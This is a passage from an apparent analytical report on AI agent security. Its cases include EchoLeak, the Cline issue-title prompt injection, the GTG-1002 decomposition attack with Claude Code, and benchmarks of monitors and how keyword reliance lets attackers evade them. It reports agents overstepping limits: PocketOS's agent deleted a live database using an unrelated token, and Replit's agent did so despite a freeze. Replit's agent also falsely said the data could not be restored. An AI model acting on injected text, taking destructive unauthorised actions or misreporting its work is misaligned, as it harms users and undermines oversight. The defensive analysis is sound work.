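Copilot's reply was text, which could not send data anywhere until another program acted on it. The vulnerability record therefore classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses, which is very close to what OWASP calls improper output handling. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares passing on unchecked output to giving users indirect access to additional functions, because a prompt can control what a model writes. In other applications, unchecked output can run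 a malicious script in someone's browser or an attacker's code on a company's server. The 2026 entry also covers insecure code written by AI assistants, according to Respan.

A check at the message boundary can work very well here because it doesn't have to judge anyone's intent. A program can remove everything except plain text from each reply, whether an attacker or a colleague prompted it. This treats everyone alike, as a blanket ban on nerve-agent recipes does, and so avoids the same-message problem.

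Copilot had a filter that removed outside links, but it missed some of the forms a link can take. A filter that permits only certain forms is safer than one that blocks known bad ones, because it also removes forms its developers never thought of. However, employees lose some useful links and images as a result.

### Design remedies and their costs

Like OWASP, Microsoft advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and to limit the damage. One way to do this is to separate trusted from untrusted text. According to Gruss, the basic design flaw is that agents use both in the same "thought process".

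The mildest form of separation is labelling. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks outside text with delimiters, puts a special symbol between its words, or encodes it, and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. This makes injection less likely to succeed, but the model still processes the hostile text and may follow it.

A stricter design keeps outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. For example, one model can plan the steps from the user's request alone, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the email and summarizes it. A hostile email can then distort the summary but can't add a step to the plan. Microsoft's FIDES system has a similar aim and uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and limits what the system may do with it.

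This also makes some useful tasks impossible. For example, an employee couldn't tell the assistant to do whatever a colleague asks in her latest email, because the email would have to determine the steps. A cruder option is to exclude outside messages from the search. Microsoft reportedly added settings that do this in certain contexts, and Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information. A salesperson whose customers all write from other companies would lose much of the benefit.

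The operator can also restrict outgoing connections. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route and took similar steps against some untrusted links. These blocks are deterministic, but they apply only to routes somebody has thought of. Copilot's application already limited the sites it would load content from, but EchoLeak bypassed the limit. An operator therefore has to consider whether an approved service might forward a request elsewhere.

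Agents with tools have many more ways to send data out. An agent might, for example, write to a public code repository. Even its choice to use a tool or not can reveal one bit of information to an observer.

Microsoft has had to patch more flaws in Copilot since EchoLeak, which shows how hard it is to close every route. The security company Varonis found one, SearchLeak, that let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through specially made web addresses (OECD, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, 2026). Microsoft patched it, and in August 2026 patched another flaw found by Varonis, which also involved prompt injection and a specially made address (OECD, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, 2026).

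The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An injected prompt can make any agent with all three steal data, and Willison (2025) identified this combination in EchoLeak. Meta's broader "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have any two of these properties without supervision but requires human approval for all three.

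An assistant like Copilot would probably lose the least by giving up the outgoing channel. It would lose some links and images but could still answer its user. Without private data, it could not answer questions about the company's work, and without untrusted content, it could not read much of the inbox. An agent that has to write to customers needs the outgoing channel, so it should need approval before it sends a message. When Copilot drafts an email in Outlook, for example, the employee has to approve the text and send it.

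Approval takes time, and it only works if people can see what they are approving. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

### Stolen publishing credentials at Cline

An injection attack did cause damage in February 2026. Cline makes an AI coding agent whose command-line version had about 90,000 downloads a week. The company used a bot based on Claude to sort reports that users filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code. An attacker put instructions in the title of a report, and the bot carried them out, according to grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reports that the attacker used this injection and a weakness in Cline's automated build system to obtain credentials for publishing new versions of the software.

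The security researcher Adnan Khan had tried to warn Cline about the flaw. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that his last email, on 7 February, went unanswered and that he published his findings two days later. Cline fixed the flaw about 30 minutes after that. But a publishing credential remained valid, and on 17 February someone used it to release an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed an AI agent called OpenClaw. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours.

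The damage was limited. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the release contained no other changes, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-1380*, a security advisory. Cline found no evidence that the attack had exposed users' data. Fewer than 4,000 machines may have been affected, since one machine can download a package more than once. But people who installed the release got an unrequested agent with full access to their computers, and the attacker could have used the same credential to distribute something much worse.

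A classifier that read the report's title might have stopped the attack at the start. Once the attacker had the credential, they could publish the release without sending anything to the bot, so a classifier on the bot's messages could not have detected it. The security company StepSecurity, which monitors newly published packages, detected the suspicious release within 14 minutes, but it stayed available for almost eight more hours. Cline could have prevented the release by revoking the credential when it fixed the flaw.

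## A hacking campaign divided into ordinary-looking tasks

In an injection attack, at least one message contains the hostile instruction, even if a classifier has trouble recognising it, but some harmful projects have no such message. In September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies by giving it tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

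### How Anthropic found the campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

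The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, perhaps four to six times per campaign, according to Anthropic's summary of the report. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

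Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a U.S. House hearing in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. One of Anthropic's several detection systems, which include hacking classifiers and rules that match known patterns, prompted an immediate human investigation. Over the next ten days, investigators banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its hacking classifiers and began to build early-warning systems for autonomous attacks.

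Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", which can't be seen in a single message. Graham added that the hackers had spread the work over many accounts, so investigators also had to link the accounts. Anthropic has not said which system first flagged the campaign, so a classifier that reads single messages may have contributed.

### What outside researchers disputed

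Nearly all the public evidence about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. He also said the techniques were off-the-shelf and existing tools could detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and research labs, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

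Others doubted that the AI had been so autonomous. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said that Claude's errors suggest advanced automation under human direction, and that existing scripts could have been similarly efficient. Klein conceded that the operation was "not fully automatic" and that people had done the hardest part, building the software that ran the attacks. He estimated that without AI the operation would have taken a team of about ten.

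How much of the work Claude did matters for forecasting how many people will be able to run such campaigns. It matters much less for detection, because a classifier would receive the same requests if people had done half the work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that Anthropic released no prompts or code samples. This gap is more relevant to detection, because outsiders can't check how innocent the individual requests looked or whether a better classifier would have flagged some of them.

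The method has spread since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated now works this way, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can download software that does much of what the GTG-1002 hackers had to build.

### Harm in a combination of requests

By Anthropic's account, this was a decomposition attack, in which requests achieve a harmful goal only in combination. Pramod and colleagues write the goal as $h$ and the requests as $q_1, \dots, q_k$, and state two conditions:

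$$\bigcup_{i} q_i \models h \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $\models$ means "is enough to achieve". The harm is then a property of the set of messages, so someone who checks them one by one will not find a harmful one.

A message-level classifier can fail completely when an attack is split across requests. Suppose every session on a service has two requests, each for either a list of a company's staff or an email in the style of its IT department. Harmless users ask for the same thing twice to get a better version, and half of them want lists while half want emails. Phishers ask for one of each. In both groups, half of all requests are for lists and half are for emails, so the total variation distance between harmful and harmless messages is 0 and a message-level classifier can only guess. The distance between whole sessions is 1, so a monitor that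 reads both requests can tell the groups apart without error.

Real malicious and legitimate sessions overlap much more than this. Some IT departments do ask for a staff list and then a draft email, so a monitor that reads the whole session can still see the same requests from an attacker and a legitimate user.

Banning the individual tasks would also do far more harm than banning nerve-agent recipes. Graham said that many of the programs Claude used in the campaign are open-source tools that defenders also use. A company that refused every request to scan a network for weaknesses would also turn away security teams checking their own networks.

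### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, published their benchmark in October 2026 to test how well monitors detect divided tasks and prompt injection. It has about 6,200 transcripts of an agent at work:

- 1,165 runs with tasks in several steps, of which 582 add up to something harmful. The harmful ones have between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven.
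- 582 harder versions of the harmful runs, with unrelated harmless requests mixed in.
- 1,644 copies of harmful runs that end with the agent refusing to go on.
- 2,828 runs in which a tool's result contains a hostile instruction. The agent obeys it in 1,881 of them and refuses in 947.

The requests and attacks came from earlier benchmarks. Gemma 4, an openly available Google model, wrote the agent's replies and made up the tools' results, so no real system was involved.

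The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were general language models with different instructions and different views of the record, and three were guard models. They measured how well each one separated harmful from harmless runs with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If $S_1$ is the score of a randomly chosen harmful run and $S_0$ that of a randomly chosen harmless one, then

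$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0).$$

A run's score is the highest suspicion score that any of its messages received. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always scores harmful runs higher than harmless ones has an AUC of 1. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds and does not depend on when in the run the highest score occurred.

The table gives results for four configurations, all with Gemma 4 as the monitor. "Caught" is the share of harmful runs flagged when the monitor flags at most 10% of harmless ones. "In time" is the share whose first flag falls inside the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the overall goal.

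| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks: AUC | Caught | In time | Injection: AUC | Caught | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message; the action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole record so far; the content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | none | none |
| Whole record so far; the action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations from the record; the agent's behaviour | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

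The monitor that judged content did best on divided tasks by AUC and was close to guessing on injection. The test's design explains much of the injection result. Every injection run contains the hostile instruction, and a run counts as harmless if the agent refused to follow it. A monitor that reacts to alarming text therefore reacts to both harmful and harmless runs. At any threshold where this monitor flagged anything, it flagged at least 63% of the runs in which the agent had refused. Such a monitor could still help warn an employee about a hostile email, but an operator can't use it to decide whether to stop the agent.

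In the first row, a monitor that saw one agent message at a time still caught 78% of the divided tasks, so dividing a task doesn't always hide it at message level. One reason is that the definition only prevents a single request from achieving the whole goal, and many of these runs include a step that is harmful in itself, such as sending a phishing email. Gemma 4 also knew the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's messages, so they may have contained hints of it. When Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 runs without telling Gemma 4 the goal, the AUC hardly changed. But they checked this with a monitor that reads the whole record, so we don't know whether such hints helped the monitor that reads single messages.

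The attacks in the benchmark are also fixed, and Pramod and colleagues say that a good score does not measure robustness to a deliberate attacker. The 78% is probably optimistic for a message-level monitor facing an attacker like GTG-1002.

### Why the alarms came too early

In the harmful divided-task runs, each configuration's first flag fell inside the window at most half the time. Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues inspected some of them and found that the monitors had often reacted to preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

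A divided task becomes suspicious gradually. Looking up a company's staff portal is barely suspicious and drafting a security notice to its staff is somewhat more so, so a monitor with a low enough threshold will flag the run before the agent has done anything wrong. With an injection, there is little to flag early because everything before the hostile instruction is ordinary work. The typical harm window is only two messages long for injections, compared with ten for divided tasks, yet the best monitor flagged injections within their window 95% of the time.

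Part of the poor result comes from how the benchmark scores timing. The monitor that judged content scored every message, including the user's, and often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, which was one message too early to get credit. After an adjustment for this, it did about as well as the monitor that judged actions. The start of the window in which a flag counts as well timed is also uncertain. A language model chose it for the divided tasks, and when another model labelled 40 of the runs, the two picked the same message in 67.5% of them. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points.

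Whether an early flag on a real attack is a failure is debatable, since it stops the attack and the attacker has no claim to an uninterrupted session. But an early flag comes before the outcome of the run is clear. In the copies where the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48% of runs with most models, far above the 10% limit. These flags were reasonable, since the user had made the same requests as in the harmful version. But the agent had already declined, so in a real service the flag would have sent a run with no harmful result to a human reviewer.

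### PASTABench and the effect of alarming words

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitors step in at the right time, but for a different kind of harm. Most of its 1,139 trajectories need no malicious user. An agent told to put efficiency ahead of safety works in a kitchen, a laboratory or an office system until something goes wrong. In one trajectory, the system reports that some files are tagged "critical asset", and the agent later bypasses the confirmation step and deletes them in bulk. A monitor should step in after the warning sign appears and before the irreversible action.

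The best of 16 models did this in 40.74% of trajectories. The requirement was stricter than the Oxford one because the monitor also had to identify the correct risk from 13 types. The best model intervened too early in 31% of trajectories and too late in 0.7%. In the remaining 27% or so, it either named the wrong risk or did not intervene. Across all 16 models, 47% of interventions were early and fewer than 1% were late, so premature alarms are a problem in both benchmarks.

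The best model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The others included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama and Qwen models, so the result covers models from 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for the strongest ones now. GPT-4o was also the main annotator of the trajectories, which may have helped it. However, human reviewers agreed with 90.4% of the annotations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second annotator, got only 24% right on the test.

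Sun and colleagues then replaced the alarming vocabulary in the trajectories with neutral words, without changing the events. The stronger closed models could still follow what was happening, but the openly available models largely lost their ability to anticipate harm because they had been reacting to words such as "critical". A monitor that relies on such words receives the whole trajectory but works much like a keyword-based message-level classifier, and an attacker can get past it by avoiding them.

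### What it costs to read the whole run

A message-level classifier reads each message once. A monitor that rereads the whole record at every message has much more to read. For $N$ messages of $\ell$ tokens each, the total is

$$\ell + 2\ell + \dots + N\ell = \frac{\ell N(N+1)}{2}.$$

With 100 messages of 500 tokens, that is about 2.5 million tokens instead of 50,000. An operator can reduce the number by scoring only the agent's messages, or can use a smaller monitor. In the Oxford tests, a 2-billion-parameter model still reached an AUC of at least 0.90 on divided tasks. But on injection, shrinking the monitor from 27 billion to 2 billion parameters lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81, even when the monitor judged actions.

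The loss of privacy is harder to measure. An agent's record may include the user's emails, files and bank details as well as their requests, and a human reviewer can see all of it if the record is flagged. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and warn against treating their AUC figures as evidence that these monitors are ready to control real traffic. Longer attacks worsen the conflict between detection and privacy. Claude kept its working context over several days in the GTG-1002 campaign, so monitoring the whole attack would have required records from all of those days, and the operator would have had to keep the same records for innocent customers.

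Late alarms were rare in both benchmarks, but Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice GTG-1002. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, considers that fast for such a complex attack. He also points out that the AI could keep working against the targets during that time. The benchmarks avoid most of this delay because each attack is in one transcript and the monitor scores it while the agent is still working.

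### When the work leaves the trajectory

An attacker can divide a project across sessions as well as messages. Pramod and colleagues describe a set-up in which one agent hands each piece of a harmful task to a different agent. A monitor that watches only one of the receiving agents sees only one piece of the attack, just as a message-level classifier does. They suggest watching the agent that hands out the work, since its record contains every piece. This helps only if the operator controls that agent. If the attacker's own software hands out the tasks, the operator has to reconstruct the project from the pieces.

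Giving a monitor more history may not be enough to detect a divided campaign. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and others in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. Such a monitor needs less stored text, but the operator still has to know which sessions belong together, which is harder when attackers use stolen access. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so their requests came in under a legitimate customer's name.

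No single company can see all the work when an attacker divides it between Claude, a competitor's model and a model on the attacker's own computer. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude. It shares technical indicators with other AI developers, which helps them look for the same attackers, but it usually does this after someone has noticed an attack.

The target's own network is one place where the separate tasks can be seen together. Scanning a company's systems sends traffic to them, and the company can monitor that traffic. Lee argues that the opening stages of the GTG-1002 attacks took place inside Anthropic's service, out of the victims' sight, but this is true of writing the attack code, not of scanning. If Beaumont is right that existing tools detect these techniques, the target's defences matter at least as much as the AI company's. Most of the attempted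 break-ins failed, although Anthropic doesn't say how many failed because of the targets' defences.

### Reading the model's internal states

Some researchers think monitors should read a language model's activations instead of judging text by producing more text. The activations at each message depend on everything the model has read before, so a detector that reads them at the end of a run can use the earlier context without a separate summary or list of quotations.

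Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, ran a strict version of the same-message test on pairs of trajectories with identical messages and final actions. The trajectories in each pair differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. The researchers had removed information from one of the two descriptions, which made that call unsafe. Three guard models did no better than chance at identifying the unsafe trajectory in each pair.

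The models' activations did contain information about which member of a pair was unsafe. At each layer, Jiao and Anderson subtracted the average activation for the safe members from the average for the unsafe ones, then scored other pairs along the resulting direction. At the best layer, the unsafe member scored higher in up to 94% of pairs in the guard models and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance, as expected if the direction reflects the safety of the action and not just the missing text.

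The direction for unsafe tool use was also nearly at right angles to the one for harmful content, such as a plainly dangerous request. Training a guard model to recognise harmful content may therefore do little to help it detect cases like one in the paper, where a user asks an agent to check an invoice and the agent pays it. The supplier and amount are correct, but the user never authorised the payment.

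Jiao and Anderson built a detector called TACIT on this finding. It passes the transcript through an ordinary language model and applies a small classifier to that model's activations. Unlike Anthropic's probe, it doesn't need the activations of the agent it is checking, so a company that rents its agent from another firm could use it too. On six benchmarks, the best version had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) of 86.2 out of 100, against 62.3 for the strongest open guard model. It also classified transcripts 82% faster than Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models tested.

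Much of that lead came from training on the same kinds of trajectory as in the test. When the researchers left each benchmark out of the training data and then tested on it, TACIT scored 65.7 and the guard model scored 61.1. An operator facing a new kind of attack should expect a lead closer to this 4.6 points.

TACIT also scores complete trajectories, so these results don't show whether it could raise an alarm at the right moment. The activations at each point depend only on the text up to there, so it could in principle score a run after every message. But it might then flag preparatory steps as early as other monitors do. Activations also can't supply context that the model never received. If a hacker scouts a network in one session and writes the attack code in another, a detector run on only the second session has no information about the first.

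## A coding agent deletes a company's database: PocketOS

The GTG-1002 hackers had to disguise their goals, but an agent can also do serious damage when nobody intends harm. In April 2026, a coding agent doing a routine task deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses.

The underlying weakness is excessive agency, third on the 2026 OWASP list. OWASP illustrates the three parts of this weakness with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The assistant has excessive functionality if its email tool can also send messages, excessive permissions if its login allows more than reading, and excessive autonomy if it can send a message without the user's approval. Fixing any one of these would stop a hostile email from making the assistant forward private messages to an attacker.

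### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on the social network X. PocketOS used the AI code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The hosting company Railway kept PocketOS's data on volumes, which are virtual disks. Crane describes these steps:

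1. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details were wrong.
3. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It looked for an API token, a string that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
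5. It sent Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the token and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database, the live one that customers used. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

All three parts of excessive agency contributed. The agent had a command line that could send any request to any web address, the token worked across the whole Railway account, and no person had to approve the deletion.

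The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. In a post published on Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that it had happened the previous afternoon, and he placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

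Railway confirms that the agent ran the command, that the token had account-wide access, and that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane is the only source for the nature of the task and the nine-second figure. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The evidence for why the agent did it is even weaker. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That fits the events, but a language model can write a fluent explanation that doesn't match the process that produced the command. The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. But the rule it quoted covers git, a program for tracking versions of code, and the deletion didn't involve git.

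### The outage and the recovery

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Deleting the volume seemed to have deleted the backups too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

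Railway still had the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored everything within 30 minutes of finding out. All the data was therefore back about two days after the deletion. The 30 hours in Crane's post is the time between the deletion and when he wrote the post.

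Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and the company also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone, because he had read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

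Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so users could change their minds. After the incident, Railway applied the same delay to deletion commands sent by programs and delayed the deletion of backups. It also promised to make each token's level of access clearer. The two policies in Railway's Guardrails feature at the time restricted public web addresses and network connections, but not deletion.

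### What a classifier would have seen

Crane published the deletion command and the agent's later explanation but not the full transcript, so we have to infer the earlier messages from his account. The request for staging work would have looked harmless, and so would the error about login details, because developers often see such errors.

A filter can recognise many tokens by their format and remove them from a file's text before the model receives it. This might have stopped the agent, but coding agents often need to read configuration files, and a command can copy a token from a file into a web request without displaying it.

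Any competent classifier would have recognised the final command as a deletion, but the command identified the volume only by an arbitrary ID, which didn't show whether it held a live database or disposable test data. Railway's customers send the same command for routine cleanup. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on Railway's forum, a user had moved a database to another region and was still paying for the old volume. The volume didn't appear in the dashboard, so the user tried to remove it with `volumeDelete`.

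Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, the same command, `volumeDelete`, destroyed a Railway customer's live data. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how the customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer deleted one of them but chose the wrong one. The correct command would have differed only in the volume ID. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

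The facts that made PocketOS's command so harmful were in Railway's systems: which volume the ID referred to, what the token allowed, and where the backups were. A guard could look up the volume before giving a verdict, but it would then rely on the environment as well as the message.

The trajectory would have given a monitor more evidence by showing that the user had asked for staging work, that nobody had requested a deletion, and that the token came from an unrelated file. The monitor could have raised an alarm on those grounds without knowing that the volume was live. But deleting a test volume can be a sensible step in staging work, so even the whole trajectory might have left some doubt.

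### The freeze at Replit

An earlier deletion would have been easier to detect from the trajectory. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds applications from plain-language instructions. He had ordered a freeze, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

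Commands that delete data are ordinary in software development, so this one would also have passed the same-message test for a harmless command, but the freeze order made it plainly unauthorised. A monitor that read both messages could have found the conflict without outside facts. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, Crane reports no instruction that specifically ruled out deleting a volume.

The trajectory might not have shown how much was at stake. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the company had not realised that the test version and the live application shared one database. SaaStr also counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

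Those warnings were only text for the model to read. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin concluded Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent violated another freeze seconds after he posted this. The platform could have enforced a freeze by removing the agent's permission to write to the database.

Replit's agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he later found that the rollback function worked. An agent's report on its own actions can be wrong even about something the user can easily test, which is another reason to be cautious about the explanation from PocketOS's agent.

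### Controls that would have saved the data

| Control | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Prevent the loss if the token allows only domain changes | Prevent the loss if the agent cannot write during a freeze |
| Separate test and live systems | Prevent the loss only if the agent cannot reach a credential for the live system | Prevent the loss, because the agent has only test data to delete |
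| Delayed deletion | Prevents permanent loss if someone notices in time | Prevents permanent loss if someone notices in time |
| Human confirmation | Reduces the chance | Reduces the chance |
| Classifier on tool calls | Reduces the chance | Reduces the chance, especially if it also reads the freeze order |

The principle of least privilege is to give each user or program only the access its task requires. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have applied it. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but conceded that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

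Even one of those narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion, because they limit where a token works but not what it can do there. PocketOS needed this token to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the live system, a token restricted to that environment might still have been able to delete its volumes. A token that allowed only domain changes could not have deleted any volume. Railway did offer finer permissions through OAuth, which gives an outside application limited access to an account, but had not designed that option for scripts like PocketOS's.

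Separating test systems from live ones has a similar weakness. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent working there could obtain a token that gave access to the live one. At Replit, the main fault was the lack of separation, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by introducing separate databases, according to Fortune. Replit's current documentation says the agent edits only the development database, and the published application has its own. But when the user publishes a new version, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted tables and columns. A careless deletion in testing could therefore still remove live data if the user publishes without checking.

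Delayed deletion doesn't require anyone to judge the command correctly. It protects equally against an agent, a thief with a stolen token and a tired engineer, and it would have protected the data of the customer who picked the wrong volume on 13 April. The database may still be offline until someone restores it, and someone has to notice before the deletion becomes permanent. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but at a company that closed for the weekend, a volume deleted on Friday afternoon would be permanently lost by Sunday afternoon.

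The delay also has to apply to every way of deleting the data. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway employee told sungkhum that dashboard deletions had had a grace period for some time, but the agent used a command that skipped it. Another post by Abdelwahab describes code that deletes a volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks some required details. Delaying the deletion whenever information is missing would be safer.

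Backups are the last resort, and they can be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026 and that backups saved only part of the data. Limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given time, as OWASP suggests, would not have helped PocketOS, because a single action was enough to delete its database.

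A domain-only token or a 48-hour delay would have made PocketOS's agent safer without taking away anything it needed for its staging work. Some people object to restricting agents at all. Larry Maccherone told ReversingLabs that "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", because an agent needs freedom to find and repair faults. PocketOS's agent was attempting a repair when it deleted the database.

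### Approval by habit

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent could supply a name as easily as an ID, so approval by text message or email is the stronger safeguard.

People often approve such requests without reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

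Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this behaviour to damage. Among 290 reports of agents harming users' files, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31 reports, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. These figures don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because the study doesn't count the sessions in which it did no harm.

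The wording of an approval prompt matters as much as the user's attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts show only the raw command. If Cursor had shown Crane the `volumeDelete` command, he would have had to recognise the volume by its ID. For example, a developer who reads 40% of prompts and recognises the danger in half of those would still let 80% of dangerous commands through.

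Railway was in a better position than Cursor to ask for confirmation, because it had a record of which volume belonged to which environment. It could have warned PocketOS that someone was about to delete its live database. Customers would rarely see such a warning, so they would be much less likely to approve the deletion by habit. This kind of confirmation would probably have saved PocketOS's data, but it still depends on a person reading it.

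### Guards that judge tool calls

A guard program can reduce the number of approval prompts by checking each tool call and sending only the doubtful ones to a person. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guard that allows the call, allows it with a warning, blocks it or asks for review. It first undoes common disguises, such as assembling the delete command from pieces. It then applies 170 rules and can pass ambiguous cases to a language model. If that model is unavailable, the guard asks for review.

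AgentTrust gave the right verdict in 95% of 300 test scenarios. It scored 96.7% on another 630, but Yang had adjusted the rules by then and does not present this as a test on unseen cases. If the 95% rate also held in ordinary work, an agent that made 200 tool calls in a session would get about ten wrong verdicts. Some would interrupt the user needlessly, which again encourages approval out of habit, and others would let a harmful action through.

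A rule that sends every `volumeDelete` call for review would be easy to write and would have caught the PocketOS command, but it would also catch every routine clean-up. AgentTrust represents an action by its type, tool, description, parameters, raw text, session and time, none of which reliably records what a volume contains or whether a backup exists. AgentTrust also keeps a history of the session and checks it for seven dangerous sequences, including credential theft and data destruction. Using this history moves AgentTrust from the message level to the trajectory level, where the borrowed token would have been relevant.

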